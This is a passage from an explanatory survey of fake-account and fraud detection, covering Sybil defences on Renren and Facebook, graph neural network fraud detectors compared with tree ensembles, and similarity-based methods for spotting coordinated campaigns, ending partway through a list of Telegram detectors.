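The Renren component also shows that SybilLimit's guarantee can mean little in practice. The guarantee is that SybilLimit will accept no more than about 10 to 20 Sybils per attack edge. The component's 63,541 Sybils had an average of 155 attack edges each, so the guarantee would allow more than 98 million Sybils and would hold even if SybilLimit accepted every Sybil in the component. With 20-step walks, the limit on the probability of a stray walk, *gw*/*n*, is 1.6, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1.

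When Alvisi and colleagues simulated Sybils of this kind on the New Orleans graph, all five methods did worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.45 for SybilLimit, 0.44 for SybilGuard and between 0.34 and 0.49 for the other three.

### What gave the Renren accounts away

Yang and colleagues had more success with simple facts about how each account made friends. They compared 1,000 Sybils with 1,000 normal users, all checked by hand. On average, other users accepted 26% of the Sybils' friend requests and 79% of the normal users' requests. The clustering coefficient among an account's first 50 friends was 0.0006 for Sybils and 0.0386 for normal users. This means that about 47 of the 1,225 possible pairs of a normal user's friends were friends with each other, compared with fewer than one pair of a Sybil's friends. Sybils also sent requests much faster than normal users.

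A rule that flagged accounts with an acceptance rate below 50%, a clustering coefficient below 0.01 and more than 20 requests in the measured period caught 98.7% of the Sybils and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the normal users. However, half of the accounts in this sample were fake. If Sybils made up one account in 180, as the figures of 660,000 Sybils among 120 million accounts suggest, about half of the flagged accounts would be genuine. Renren's deployed version adjusted its thresholds continually and probably did better. About 1.5% of the accounts banned each day led to complaints, and nearly half of those complaints concerned real Sybils, though some wrongly banned users may never have complained.

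An LLM-driven account with a convincing persona can send friend requests slowly, since a program can easily wait. Low clustering is harder to avoid, because good writing does not make an account's friends know one another. The account's clustering would no longer stand out, though, if its friends all came from one club, school or fan community, where people already know each other.

The acceptance rate depends on how favorably strangers judge the persona. Renren's Sybils had complete profiles and attractive photographs, but people still turned down three in four of their requests, probably because most users expect to know the person asking. A persona that can hold a conversation and shares the recipient's interests should do better, but how much better is unknown. Acceptance rates are also unavailable on platforms such as X, where an account can usually follow people without their approval.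 The nearest equivalent there is how many of those people follow the account back.

The acceptance rate also matters because, as Alvisi and colleagues point out, requiring a minimum rate can push Sybils into the closed groups that conductance exposes. Suppose a platform flags any account whose requests succeed less than half the time, and genuine users accept one fake request in ten. Ten requests to genuine users then produce one acceptance and nine refusals, so a Sybil needs other Sybils to accept eight more requests to reach 50%. (Alvisi and colleagues give seven.) If *p* is the share of fake requests that genuine users accept, a Sybil needs 1/*p* − 2 Sybil links per attack edge, and the group's conductance is at most *p*/(2 − 3*p*).

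| Fake requests that genuine users accept | Sybil links needed per attack edge | Highest possible conductance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 0.06 |
| 26% (Renren) | 1.8 | 0.21 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |

At a 10% acceptance rate, the Sybils have to befriend one another to pass the check, which creates a closed group that a random-walk method could find. At 50%, they can pass without doing so. A better persona therefore weakens both defences, because fewer accounts fall below the minimum acceptance rate and the others have less need to befriend one another.

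### Groups of Sybils on Renren

A later study, *Understanding Sybil Groups in the Wild* (Jiang, Shan and colleagues, 2015), examined a different sample of Renren accounts, with 985,797 accounts in 2,440 groups. An earlier detector had confirmed these as Sybil groups because their members acted at similar times. The operators put their effort into creating accounts and little into linking them. When two components inside a group merged, one of them was a single account in 95% of cases.

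Some groups did have many links with other groups. Jiang and colleagues called two groups strongly tied if the number of links between them exceeded the square root of the product of their sizes, so two groups of 400 accounts needed more than 400 links. They then sorted the groups into communities by these ties. Of the resulting communities, 81% held only one group, but the largest held 79 groups and 137,004 accounts, which they thought were probably under common control. The evidence for that is suggestive at best, because accidental links of the kind Yang and colleagues described could also pass a threshold based only on group size.

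The clearest signs of fake accounts were in their profiles. In 54% of the Sybil groups, more than half the members had no profile photo, while in 91% of normal groups fewer than 5% lacked one. In half of the Sybil groups, more than two members on average shared each photo. Some accounts had email addresses at domains that did not exist. Generative AI makes it easy to give each account its own photo, but it does not fix false contact details. Renren had banned 147,388 of the accounts by the time of the study, 43% of them within a day of registration but 13% only after more than 100 days.

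Shared timing revealed the groups in this sample. *Uncovering social network Sybils in the wild* (2014), the journal version of the 2011 study, also reports that Sybils with no social ties to one another still launched attacks together.

### SybilEdge and the people who receive requests

*Friend or Faux*, by Facebook researchers Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020), presents SybilEdge, which judges a new account by whom it sends friend requests to and how those people respond. Like earlier methods, it uses genuine users' choices to expose fakes, but it does not look for a closed region. Some users receive a disproportionate share of fake accounts' requests, and some are much better than others at rejecting them. Over a third of Facebook users were at least 1.5 times as likely to accept requests from one kind of account, genuine or fake, as from the other.

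SybilEdge starts with the odds that any new account is fake and multiplies them by two ratios for each request:

- how often fakes choose this recipient, relative to how often genuine users do
- how likely this recipient is to give this answer to a fake, relative to a genuine user

Suppose 5% of new accounts are fake, so the odds that a new account is fake are 1 to 19, and a new user, Cara, sends Ada a request. A fake account's request is three times as likely to go to Ada as a genuine user's. Ada declines 80% of fake requests and 20% of genuine ones, so a fake request is four times as likely to be declined. If she declines Cara, the odds are multiplied by 3 and by 4 to give 12 to 19, a 39% probability that Cara is fake. Cara then befriends Ben, who accepts everyone and is equally likely to be chosen by fake and genuine users. Both of his ratios are 1, so the probability stays at 39%.

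Indiscriminate friends like Ben would have misled the older methods. In a test on a country with about a million Facebook users, SybilRank rated some fakes with many such friends as more trustworthy than genuine users with few friends. The best of the older methods reached an AUC of 0.77, but dropped to 0.5 for new users who had sent more than 45 requests. On Facebook as a whole, SybilEdge reached 0.91 for accounts less than a week old that had sent more than 15 requests. It reached 0.80 using only the recipients' answers, so including the choice of recipients improved detection considerably. An account's rejection rate alone, which was a strong signal on Renren, generally gave an AUC below 0.7.

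A fake account can do harm as soon as it has friends, so early detection matters. In *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks*, Breuer, Tingley and colleagues (2023) found that the median new fake account that ever befriended a genuine Facebook user sent 16 friend requests before its first success. Their algorithm, PreAttacK, does not need to know whether requests are accepted. It compares the people a new account approaches, and those who approach it, with the past contacts of known fakes and known genuine users. It reached an AUC of about 0.9 after 20 requests sent and received. They suggest that it could also work with follows on Twitter, which need no acceptance.

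Both algorithms learned from accounts that Facebook's other classifiers had already labelled. Any fake those classifiers missed would count as genuine in both training and testing, so the AUC measures how early an algorithm can spot the kinds of fake that Facebook eventually finds. SybilEdge still scored above 0.80 when the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels at random. Unlike these random errors, the accounts of one careful operator would resemble one another and all carry the same wrong label.

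Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg also simulated fakes that chose their targets in different ways, including at random, and SybilEdge remained nearly perfect after an average of 20 requests. But the simulated recipients responded as real Facebook users had responded to earlier fakes. If people couldn't distinguish a persona from an interesting stranger, they would respond differently, and the ratio for each answer would move towards 1.

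The choice of recipients may be the more durable signal. An LLM can control how an account approaches someone, but the operator's aim limits who is worth approaching. If an operator wants to reach the same people as earlier campaigns did, its accounts' requests will resemble those of earlier fakes, however well the accounts write.

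## How do graph neural networks find fraud in payment and contact records?

Sybil defences use only links and people's responses to requests. Banks, lenders and phone companies have more data, including a profile and history for each customer and many fraud cases confirmed by their investigators. A graph neural network (GNN) can learn from all of this at once. It classifies an account by repeatedly combining the account's features with those of its neighbours, and it learns from the confirmed cases which combinations indicate fraud.

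### Patterns in payments

Launderers hide the origin of money by moving it through many accounts. Suppose an account holding 45,000 dollars from a crime pays 5,000 dollars to each of nine others. These payments form a fan-out in the transaction graph. If the nine recipients then pay the money on to the same final account, their payments form a fan-in, and the whole pattern is called scatter-gather. A check on single accounts finds little, because each intermediary has received and sent one modest sum, but the graph contains nine paths from the first account to the last.

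In *Tide* (2026), van den Beukel, Rožanec and Varbanescu collect further patterns from research on money laundering. These patterns include cycles like the one between Cara, Dev and Eli, long chains of intermediaries, groups of four or more accounts that all deal with one another, and loops in which money leaves a country and returns.

Many honest payments have the same shapes. An employer paying monthly wages creates a fan-out, and customers paying a shop create a fan-in. Van den Beukel and colleagues therefore define patterns by timing as well as shape, such as money that leaves an account almost as soon as it arrives, or apparently unrelated people who pay in cash at nearly the same moment. Banks have traditionally relied on fixed rules, such as a limit on the size of a transfer, and often more than 95% of the resulting alerts are false.

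### Patterns in calls and contacts

Phone companies used contact graphs to detect subscription fraud, in which someone opens an account under a false identity and never pays the bill. Their early detectors examined one phone at a time for signs such as long calls or heavy late-night use. In 2002, Cortes and colleagues instead maintained a small graph around each phone, containing the numbers it had the most contact with. According to the survey *Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description* (2014), fraudulent phones were close together in these graphs because fraudsters called one another or the same numbers.

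*Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) reports that much of the later work on phone fraud still uses the duration, frequency and timing of calls and the pattern of who calls whom, and ignores the conversation itself. Like dense-block search, these detectors are therefore unaffected by how well a caller or an LLM chooses its words.

An edge in the *DGraph* loan data means that one borrower named another as an emergency contact, which is weaker evidence of a joint scheme. Huang and colleagues found that fraudsters were less similar to the contacts they named than normal users were to theirs. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the average was 0.242 for fraudsters and 0.324 for normal users. Fraudsters also tended to enter their contacts within a shorter time, and 19% of fraudsters had complete profiles, compared with 42% of normal users.

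Two thirds of the people in this graph have never borrowed, so they are neither fraudsters nor proven good customers. But when Huang and colleagues removed them, the graph broke into 605,194 pieces, 380,490 of which were single people, and the AUC of a simple GNN fell from 0.76 to 0.72.

### One round of message passing

A GNN represents account *i* by a list of numbers, h_i. At the start this list holds the account's features, x_i, such as its age or average payment. In each round, or layer, the account receives a message, m_i, that summarises its neighbours, N(i), and the model uses it to update the list. In their review *Graph Neural Networks for Financial Fraud Detection* (2024), Cheng, Zou and colleagues write round *k* as

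m_i^(k) = AGGREGATE({h_j^(k−1) : j ∈ N(i)})

h_i^(k) = UPDATE(h_i^(k−1), m_i^(k), x_i)

AGGREGATE combines the neighbours' lists in a way that ignores their order, such as averaging. UPDATE merges the result with the account's own list, usually by multiplying both by learned weights and applying a simple non-linear function. After one round an account's list reflects its neighbours, and after two it also reflects their neighbours. A classifier turns the final list into a fraud score. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors on accounts with known labels.

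Two rounds are enough to connect the ends of a scatter-gather pattern, but the choice of AGGREGATE matters. Nine payments of 5,000 dollars have the same average as one, so a model that only averages can't recognise a fan-in. A model that sums gets 45,000 dollars for the nine payments and 5,000 for the one. Cycles are harder to recognise, because every account makes one payment and receives one whether the cycle has three accounts or six. If the amounts and features are the same, all the messages are identical in every round, and the network can't tell the two cycles apart. Developers can get around this by computing structural facts in advance and adding them to each account's features.

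Averaging can also erase a signal that was clear at the start. Suppose each account has a single feature, with a value of 1 for fraudsters and 0 for everyone else, and a fraudster has nine honest neighbours. A graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the simplest GNNs, treats each account as one of its own neighbours. If every account has nine neighbours, and we leave out the learned weights, one round gives the fraudster a value of

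(1 + 9 × 0) / 10 = 0.1

Each of the nine honest neighbours is connected to the fraudster and eight honest accounts, so its value is also (0 + 1 + 8 × 0) / 10 = 0.1. No learned weight can now separate the fraudster from the accounts it linked to, although a model that ignored the graph would have made no mistakes. If the honest neighbours have no other contacts in common, a second round gives the fraudster 0.1 and each neighbour 0.02, but ordinary variation between accounts could easily hide a gap that small.

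Averaging works well when linked accounts tend to be of the same kind (homophily). Ten fraudsters who all pay one another keep a value of (1 + 9) / 10 = 1. If each of them also pays 90 honest accounts, the value drops to 10/100, or 0.1. The graph then has high heterophily, meaning that links often join accounts of different kinds. This camouflage lowers the average but leaves FRAUDAR's score unchanged.

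Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020) call this relation camouflage in *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, and distinguish it from feature camouflage, in which fraudsters disguise the account or its content. They already listed text-generating models as one way to do the latter.

One simple protection is to keep an account's own numbers separate from its neighbours' average. GraphSAGE, another standard GNN, can do this by placing the two side by side. The fraudster in the example then has the pair (1, 0), each of its neighbours has (0, 0.11), and accounts further away have (0, 0).

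Graph neural networks have had mixed results on real data. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *FinFraudBench*, built two large graphs from tables of card and bank transactions. On the card graph, GraphSAGE reached an AUC of 0.91, a neural network that did not use the links reached 0.88, and GCN reached 0.82. The order reversed on the bank graph, where GCN reached 0.95, the network without links 0.94 and GraphSAGE 0.93.

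### Choosing which neighbours count

Dou and colleagues' detector, CARE-GNN, discards neighbours that seem unlike the account being examined. A small classifier first scores each account from its features alone. The similarity of two accounts is 1 minus the difference between their scores. For each type of link, CARE-GNN keeps only the most similar share of an account's neighbours and averages them.

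Suppose a fraudster has two accomplices and eight honest accounts as neighbours, and the small classifier scores fraudsters at 0.9 and honest accounts at 0.1. The accomplices then have a similarity of 1 to the fraudster, and the honest accounts 0.2. If each fraudster has a value of 1 and each honest account 0, the average over the fraudster and all ten neighbours is 3/11, or 0.27. If CARE-GNN keeps the most similar 20% of neighbours, only the accomplices remain and the average is 1. The model finds the right share by trial and error, moving it up or down by a fixed step after each pass through the training data, depending on whether the remaining neighbours have become more similar on average.

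PC-GNN ("pick and choose") also selects neighbours. Because fraudsters are so rare that ordinary training favours models that miss them, it also balances fraudsters and legitimate users in its training samples. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) lists this remedy alongside CARE-GNN's selection of neighbours. For phone fraud, *GAT-COBO* (2023) uses cost-sensitive training, which penalises some errors more heavily than others.

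A recent variant keeps all the neighbours but gives them unequal weight. In *RGH-GNN* (2026), Hari, Sahayam and Srinivasavarma train a separate model to score the risk of each card payment, then use these scores to weight the messages that payments send to accounts. In a simplified example, an account has one fraudulent payment among ten, so the plain average is 0.1. If the fraudulent payment has a risk score of 0.9 and the others 0.1, the weighted average is 0.9 / (0.9 + 9 × 0.1) = 0.5. On a public set of card payments, the method reached an AUC of 0.914, higher than standard GNNs reached on the same graph.

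All these methods assess neighbours by their features. If the accomplices' features resembled those of honest neighbours, CARE-GNN's small classifier would score everyone at about 0.1, and the filter would have no basis for selecting the accomplices over the others.

### Keeping the differences between neighbours

Spectral methods keep the honest neighbours and record how an account differs from them. They treat a feature as a signal spread over the graph. Averaging acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps values that change slowly between neighbours and removes sharp differences. A high-pass filter keeps the sharp differences and removes the slow changes. In its simplest form, it subtracts the neighbours' average from the account's own value. The fraudster among nine honest accounts gets 1 − 0 = 1, each of its neighbours gets −0.11, and accounts further away get 0.

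A high-pass filter alone would miss the ten fraudsters who pay only one another, because each is identical to its neighbours and the difference between them is 0. BWGNN, a widely used fraud detector, therefore applies several band-pass filters, each keeping a different range of frequencies between the lowest and the highest. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection with Dual-Path Graph Filtering* (He, Gan and Yu, 2026) combines such filters with a second graph that links accounts with similar features. It smooths the signal only on the second graph, where neighbours are more likely to be of the same kind.

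### Adaptive camouflage on WeChat Pay

Filters and neighbour selection both work only if fraudsters still differ in some way from honest customers. In *Grad* (2025), Yang, Cheng and colleagues report that this difference has become small on WeChat Pay. Some fraudsters there commit fraud only occasionally and have transaction histories much like those of ordinary customers, which the researchers call adaptive camouflage. By their measure, fraudsters were 83.2% similar to benign users, compared with 41.8% in the Amazon review dataset, a standard test for fraud detectors. They also argue that spectral detectors drift back towards plain averaging during training, because honest accounts vastly outnumber fraudulent ones.

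The detector Grad generates new links. It first shuffles all users into random groups of 32, which separates fraudsters from the neighbours they had used as cover. It then uses labelled cases to learn a representation that places fraudsters close to one another and far from honest users.

A diffusion model, best known for generating images, treats the table of links within each group as a picture. It learns to remove noise from such tables and can then produce new ones from pure noise. During generation, the learned representation steers the model towards links between similar users, and a penalty keeps the number of links per user realistic. Grad then applies band-pass filters to the original and generated links and learns how much weight to give each set. If nine generated neighbours of a fraudster are also fraudsters, averaging no longer dilutes the signal.

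| Test | AUC, best rival | AUC, Grad | Average precision, best rival | Average precision, Grad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat Pay, 4,371 users | 0.908 | 0.920 | 0.848 | 0.882 |
| WeChat Pay, 441,640 users | 0.869 | 0.943 | 0.849 | 0.901 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.973 | 0.979 | 0.881 | 0.897 |
| YelpChi reviews | 0.902 | 0.991 | 0.638 | 0.964 |
| WeChat Pay, live test | 0.803 | 0.933 | 0.791 | 0.880 |

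The live test compared Grad with two models that WeChat Pay already used. Their average precision was about as high as their AUC, which seldom happens when fraud is as rare as it is in WeChat Pay's data (0.33%). Fraudsters were probably much more common among the tested accounts than among customers in general, so the scores are little help in estimating how many false alarms Grad would raise across the whole service.

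The larger offline test also shows that the original links did little to help the older methods. A support vector machine, which used only users' features, had an average precision of 0.83. The best rival GNN reached only 0.85, BWGNN 0.76 and GCN 0.61. Grad itself dropped to 0.64 without its generated links.

Those links connect users with similar learned representations, whether or not the users ever dealt with one another. Part of Grad's gain therefore probably comes from better use of features and labels rather than from uncovering real ties between fraudsters.

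### Decision trees against graph neural networks

The methods compared with Grad did not include tree ensembles, which the finance industry has long used to detect fraud. A decision tree classifies an account through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, and an ensemble combines the answers of many trees. XGBoost, a popular kind, builds its trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. These models take tables as input and have no built-in way to use a graph.

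In *GADBench* (2023), Tang, Hua and colleagues gave XGBoost information about each account's neighbours. They averaged the neighbours' features, averaged those averages over the neighbours again, and added the results to the account's own features. This step involves no learning. They compared the resulting model, XGB-Graph, with 28 others on ten datasets from social media, online reviews, finance and crowdsourced work. The table gives the average precision of some of these models after tuning. Its last column leaves out T-Social because two of the 29 models could not finish training on it.

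| Model | YelpChi (reviews) | T-Finance (payments) | T-Social (friendships) | DGraph (contacts) | Average of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGB-Graph | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.038 | 0.59 |
| XGBoost, no graph | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.55 |
| BWGNN | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.040 | 0.50 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.49 |
| PC-GNN | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.034 | 0.47 |
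| Neural network, no graph | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.027 | 0.44 |
| GCN | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.038 | 0.36 |

XGBoost without any graph did better on average than every GNN. XGB-Graph and a similar model based on random forests, another kind of tree ensemble, had the best scores on six of the ten datasets. They also needed less time and memory than the GNNs.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because fraudsters tend to form several small clusters scattered among honest accounts. Trees can draw a separate boundary around each cluster, whereas GNNs usually end in a layer that draws smooth, continuous boundaries. GNNs were more competitive on the three datasets whose features came entirely from text, perhaps because a single tree uses only a few of the hundreds of closely related numbers that represent a text.

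The trees' performance also dropped less on new accounts. On Elliptic, a graph of Bitcoin payments, the researchers hid the features and links of the test accounts during training, just as a bank has no data on future customers when it trains a model. The average precision of GHRN, one of the best GNNs, fell from 0.87 to 0.25, while that of XGB-Graph fell from 0.90 to 0.76.

The ranking varied, however. On YelpChi, with 100 labelled examples, CARE-GNN had an average precision of 0.69, compared with 0.25 for XGB-Graph. CARE-GNN distinguishes between types of link, such as two reviews by the same user and two reviews of the same product, while XGB-Graph treats all links alike. On Amazon, with the same number of labels, XGB-Graph was ahead, at 0.84 compared with 0.59.

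Cheng and colleagues conclude from more than 100 studies that GNNs significantly outperform traditional methods. The GADBench results suggest such conclusions depend heavily on which traditional methods a study includes. In GADBench, for example, XGB-Graph scored 0.91 on YelpChi, much closer to Grad's 0.96 than to the 0.64 of Grad's best rival. However, XGB-Graph trained on 70% of the data and Grad on 40%.

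### Findings since 2023

Later work mostly supports the simple approach. *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested it outside fraud detection. The method summarises each node's neighbours with fixed averages, sums, maximums and minimums, then passes the results to an ordinary neural network. It matched or beat the best GNNs on 12 of 14 general benchmarks. Two kinds of boosted tree were the best detectors in the artificial payment data of van den Beukel and colleagues, where between 0.10% and 0.19% of the activity is illicit. The researchers adjusted the difficulty of the data while watching how well detectors performed, so the ranking is more informative than the scores.

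Other researchers have kept the table but replaced the trees with tabular foundation models, which are neural networks already trained on a very large number of tables. These models can classify new rows after being shown a few labelled examples. *Tabular Foundation Models are Strong Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) converts a graph into a table by adding neighbour summaries and measures of each node's position in the graph.

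*BRACE* (Wei, Yang and Xiang, 2026) improved on this by building several tables per graph. One holds only each account's own features, and the others hold neighbour averages or the results of band-pass filters. BRACE weights the predictions from each table by how well they fit the labelled cases, and it outperformed the single-table method on four GADBench graphs. The paper also found that neighbour averages alone hide fraudsters in heterophilous graphs, so the plain averaging in XGB-Graph may not improve much further.

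The strongest recent evidence for GNNs comes from Chen and colleagues' FinFraudBench. Its graphs contain six kinds of node (transactions, customers, cards, merchants, categories and locations), and models that treat each kind differently did best overall. The best model reached an AUC of 0.92 on the card graph and 0.97 on the bank graph, compared with 0.88 and 0.94 for a neural network that did not use the links. But FinFraudBench did not test tree ensembles, and its main results come from test sets in which half the transactions are fraudulent, while the actual fraud rates in the two datasets are 0.52% and 0.15%.

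LLMs can also act as the detector, but neighbours' text can then dilute the text of the account being examined. In *DGP* (2026), Li, Hu and colleagues note that each neighbour may come with more than 1,500 tokens, or word fragments, of text. All the accounts within two steps can add up to 2 million tokens, of which less than 0.1% come from the examined account. Their method gives the LLM this account's full text and only short summaries of its neighbours. It improved average precision by up to 6.8% over earlier methods.

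### Features, labels and informative neighbours

None of these models works well without informative features. Every method scored poorly on *DGraph*, where the best average precision in Huang and colleagues' tests was 0.044, compared with 0.013 for guessing. Tang and colleagues explain that the graph is very sparse and that nearly all the fraudsters have the same features as some normal users. Node2Vec, which uses only the links, reached an AUC of 0.63. The specialised detectors CARE-GNN and PC-GNN scored 0.74 and 0.73, below GraphSAGE's 0.78, which led Huang and colleagues to suspect that earlier fraud detectors were overfitted to a few popular datasets. The operator of an LLM-driven account can control its profile and posts more easily than its other features.

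The models also need many confirmed cases. XGB-Graph's average precision on YelpChi was 0.87 when it trained on 70% of the reviews, about 32,000, but 0.25 when it trained on 100. Label quality also matters. YelpChi's labels come from Yelp's own review filter, which is about 90% accurate, so a model that scores well has largely learned to imitate that filter. A lender eventually finds out which customers did not repay, and WeChat Pay sends high-risk accounts to experts and uses their verdicts to update its models. Covert persuasion produces no outcome like a missed repayment, so a platform learns that an account belonged to a hidden network only if someone exposes it.

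Finally, neighbours' data helps only when it adds information that an account's own features lack. On T-Social, a graph of 5.8 million social media users, adding averages of neighbours' features raised XGBoost's average precision from 0.17 to 0.97. On Elliptic, it raised average precision only from 0.77 to 0.78.

In the worst case, links don't help. Wei and colleagues also tried to predict the credit ratings of banks from a network of loans between them. Banks keep these loans confidential, so the network was an estimate. In 18 of 20 quarters, the most common rating among a bank's neighbours was a worse guide to its own rating than chance, and every GNN did worse than a comparable neural network without links. Rewiring the links at random changed the GNNs' scores by at most 0.37 points out of 100.

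A social platform could run the same rewiring test before it trains a GNN on its follow graph. Follows are easier to fake than payments, and LLM-driven accounts that follow mainly genuine users would resemble the fraudster with nine honest neighbours. If the detector worked as well with random links as with real ones, it would be relying on profiles and posts alone.

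## Can coordination be seen when the accounts are not connected to one another?

Accounts that spread one message for one operator tend to act in related ways even if they never follow one another. An analyst can therefore draw a graph from their actions, like the co-action network that joined Cara, Dev and Eli. The graph is useful only if genuine users act more independently than the operator's accounts.

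### From posts to a network

Pacheco and colleagues start with a conjecture about how accounts might reveal their coordination, then choose a trace to match it. A trace is any recorded detail that accounts can have in common, such as a linked web page, hashtag, repost, image, username or posting time. If the analyst suspects that an operator is promoting one website, for example, the natural trace is the links in each post.

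The next step is to build a table with a row for each account and a column for each item, such as a shared page. Each cell holds the number of times the account used the item. Dense-block detectors search a similar table for a nearly full rectangle. Pacheco and colleagues instead compare pairs of rows, so they can link two accounts that have only a few items in common, provided those items are unusual.

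A match on an obscure page is stronger evidence than a match on a popular one, so the method multiplies each count by a weight that falls as more accounts use the item. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use the formula

weight = ln(1 + N/n)

where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a page that three of them shared has a weight of 5.8, and a music video that 600 of them shared has a weight of 0.98.

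The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their weighted rows. It is 0 if they have no item in common and 1 if their rows have the same proportions. Suppose Ada and Ben each shared the popular video and three obscure pages, with none of the pages in common. Their similarity is 0.25 without the weights and 0.01 with them. Cara, Dev and Eli shared the same four pages and nothing else, so each pair of them has a similarity of 1 with or without the weights.

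The analyst then discards all but the strongest edges and examines each group of accounts that stays connected. Pacheco and colleagues also leave out accounts with little activity, because two accounts that have each posted a single image can match by chance. They tried the method on five kinds of trace from Twitter.

| Trace | Topic | Activity required | Edges kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
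| Usernames passed between accounts | Any | 10 log entries | All | 7,879 accounts, including a group of 722 that shared 181 names |
| Images | Hong Kong protests | 5 tweets with images | Top 1% | 315 accounts in three groups, one for the protests and two against |
| Same hashtags in the same order | 2018 US midterm elections | 5 tweets and 5 hashtags in a day | All | 1,809 accounts |
| Retweets | The White Helmets, Syrian volunteers | 10 retweets | Top 0.5% | Groups for and against the organisation |
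| Posts in the same half-hours | Cryptocurrencies | 8 tweets | Top 0.5% | Groups promoting particular coins, and unrelated spam |

In explaining the hashtag test, the paper notes that an operator could use a language model such as GPT-2 to reword messages and avoid duplicate text. The reworded posts would probably keep the same hashtags, because hashtags determine which audience sees them. On one day in October 2018, the largest group in this test had 404 accounts that all posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president after gun deaths. The smallest groups included a pair of accounts advertising an online casino and a pair linking to a list of candidates endorsed by an animal welfare organisation. All three groups passed the same test, so shared hashtags alone could not show which of them, if any, were deceiving people.

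It couldn't show which accounts were automated either. Pacheco and colleagues ran a bot detector on the coordinated accounts from three of the case studies, and in two of them most accounts looked human. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* likewise cites studies that found little or no correlation between coordination and automation.

### How much similarity is surprising?

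Keeping a fixed share of the strongest edges always leaves some pairs of accounts linked, even on a platform where nobody coordinates. Researchers also choose different shares. Three of the case studies above kept 1% or 0.5%, and *X under Musk's leadership*, a study of hate speech and inauthentic activity on X, kept 0.1%. Elmas and colleagues kept 0.001% in their study of the Israel-Hamas war.

Raw counts of matches also favour busy accounts. Two news outlets that cover the same war publish many similar posts, however independent they are. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested detectors on the messaging service Telegram, large news channels at first outranked the campaigns they were looking for. They therefore divide the number of matching posts, c, by the geometric mean of the numbers of posts that the two accounts published, n₁ and n₂:

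w = c/√(n₁n₂)

Twelve matches between accounts with 40 and 90 posts give 12/√(40 × 90) = 0.2. Fifty matches between two outlets with 1,000 posts each give 50/√(1,000 × 1,000) = 0.05. The outlets have about four times as many matches, but the small accounts share a much larger fraction of their output.

This measure assumes that a campaign makes up a good part of what its members publish. Unlike FRAUDAR's score, it falls with every unrelated post. If the two small accounts had published 400 and 900 posts, most of them on other subjects, the same 12 matches would give a score of only 0.02.

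Silva and colleagues replace the fixed threshold with a null model, which estimates how similar two accounts would be by chance. The model keeps each account's activity and each item's popularity, but assigns items to accounts at random. Repeating this 100,000 times gives the range of similarities expected from two accounts as active as the pair in question. The pair's p-value is roughly the share of random draws that produce a similarity at least as high as the real one.

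The similarity expected by chance between two accounts depends heavily on how active they are. In data on a Cuban influence operation, the typical chance similarity between two equally active accounts rose from about 0.2 when each had used hashtags ten times to above 0.9 when each had used them 500 times. Two pairs of accounts in the data both had a similarity of about 0.74, so any fixed threshold would have treated them alike. Yet chance produced a value that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair and more than 90% of the time for the more active one.

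They then ranked accounts by multiplying the p-values for retweets, hashtags and links across all the accounts each one resembled. They tested the ranking on nine state-linked operations that a platform had exposed, together with ordinary accounts that had discussed the same topics at the same time. The average AUC was 0.75, but it ranged from 1.00 for an operation from Venezuela to 0.34 for one from Iran. An AUC below 0.5 means the ordinary accounts looked more coordinated than the operation did.

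The method also needs a lot of data on each account. Only about half of the 9,822 operation accounts were active enough to rank, and outside the largest operation only about a third were. Silva and colleagues add that the null model does not account for topics, communities or timing, so people with the same interests can still look coordinated.

Timing is central to the method of Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*. When two accounts use the same item, the match adds

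e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1)

to the weight of their edge, where Δt is the time between the two actions, n is the number of accounts that used the item and β sets how fast the evidence fades. A page that only three accounts shared adds 0.5 if two of them shared it at the same moment. If β halves the value every hour, it adds 0.25 after one hour and 0.125 after two. A page that 1,001 accounts shared adds at most 0.001. The method chooses β separately for each trace, by looking for the value at which the network divides most cleanly into groups.

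It also keeps each trace in its own layer and searches for groups across all the layers. The researchers compared it with older methods on 26 labelled datasets. Methods that used a single trace did well only if the campaign used that trace. Counting shared retweets, for instance, failed on the Iranian campaigns. The layered model had the best average rank on a measure that gives high scores to large groups made up almost entirely of campaign accounts. But its best group often contained only a small part of the campaign, so an analyst would still have to find the remaining members.

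### LLM-written campaigns among real Telegram channels

Datasets of exposed operations contain only campaigns that a platform caught, and most public ones predate LLM-driven accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis avoided both problems by writing campaigns with an LLM and planting them in real Telegram data, so they knew every member. Telegram suits the question because it lacks the usual follow graph. Its channels broadcast to subscribers and forward one another's posts.

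They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels, posted in English or Russian between March and August 2025. About a fifth of the messages concerned the war in Gaza or the conflict between Israel and Iran. Each planted campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels, usually 10. Every channel borrowed the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day about the news, along with one or four posts that pushed the campaign's claim. All the claims were fictional, such as a story about an invented relief group diverting aid convoys, and nothing appeared on Telegram itself. The researchers made 20 kinds of campaign, each in three versions, and tested five detectors on them:

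- **Identical text** matches two channels that post the same words within an hour.
- **Shared links** matches two channels that post the same web address within an hour.
- **Synchrony** matches two channels that post in the same two-minute periods more often than their activity would predict.
- **Similar wording** matches posts within six hours of each other that use largely the same words and pairs of words.
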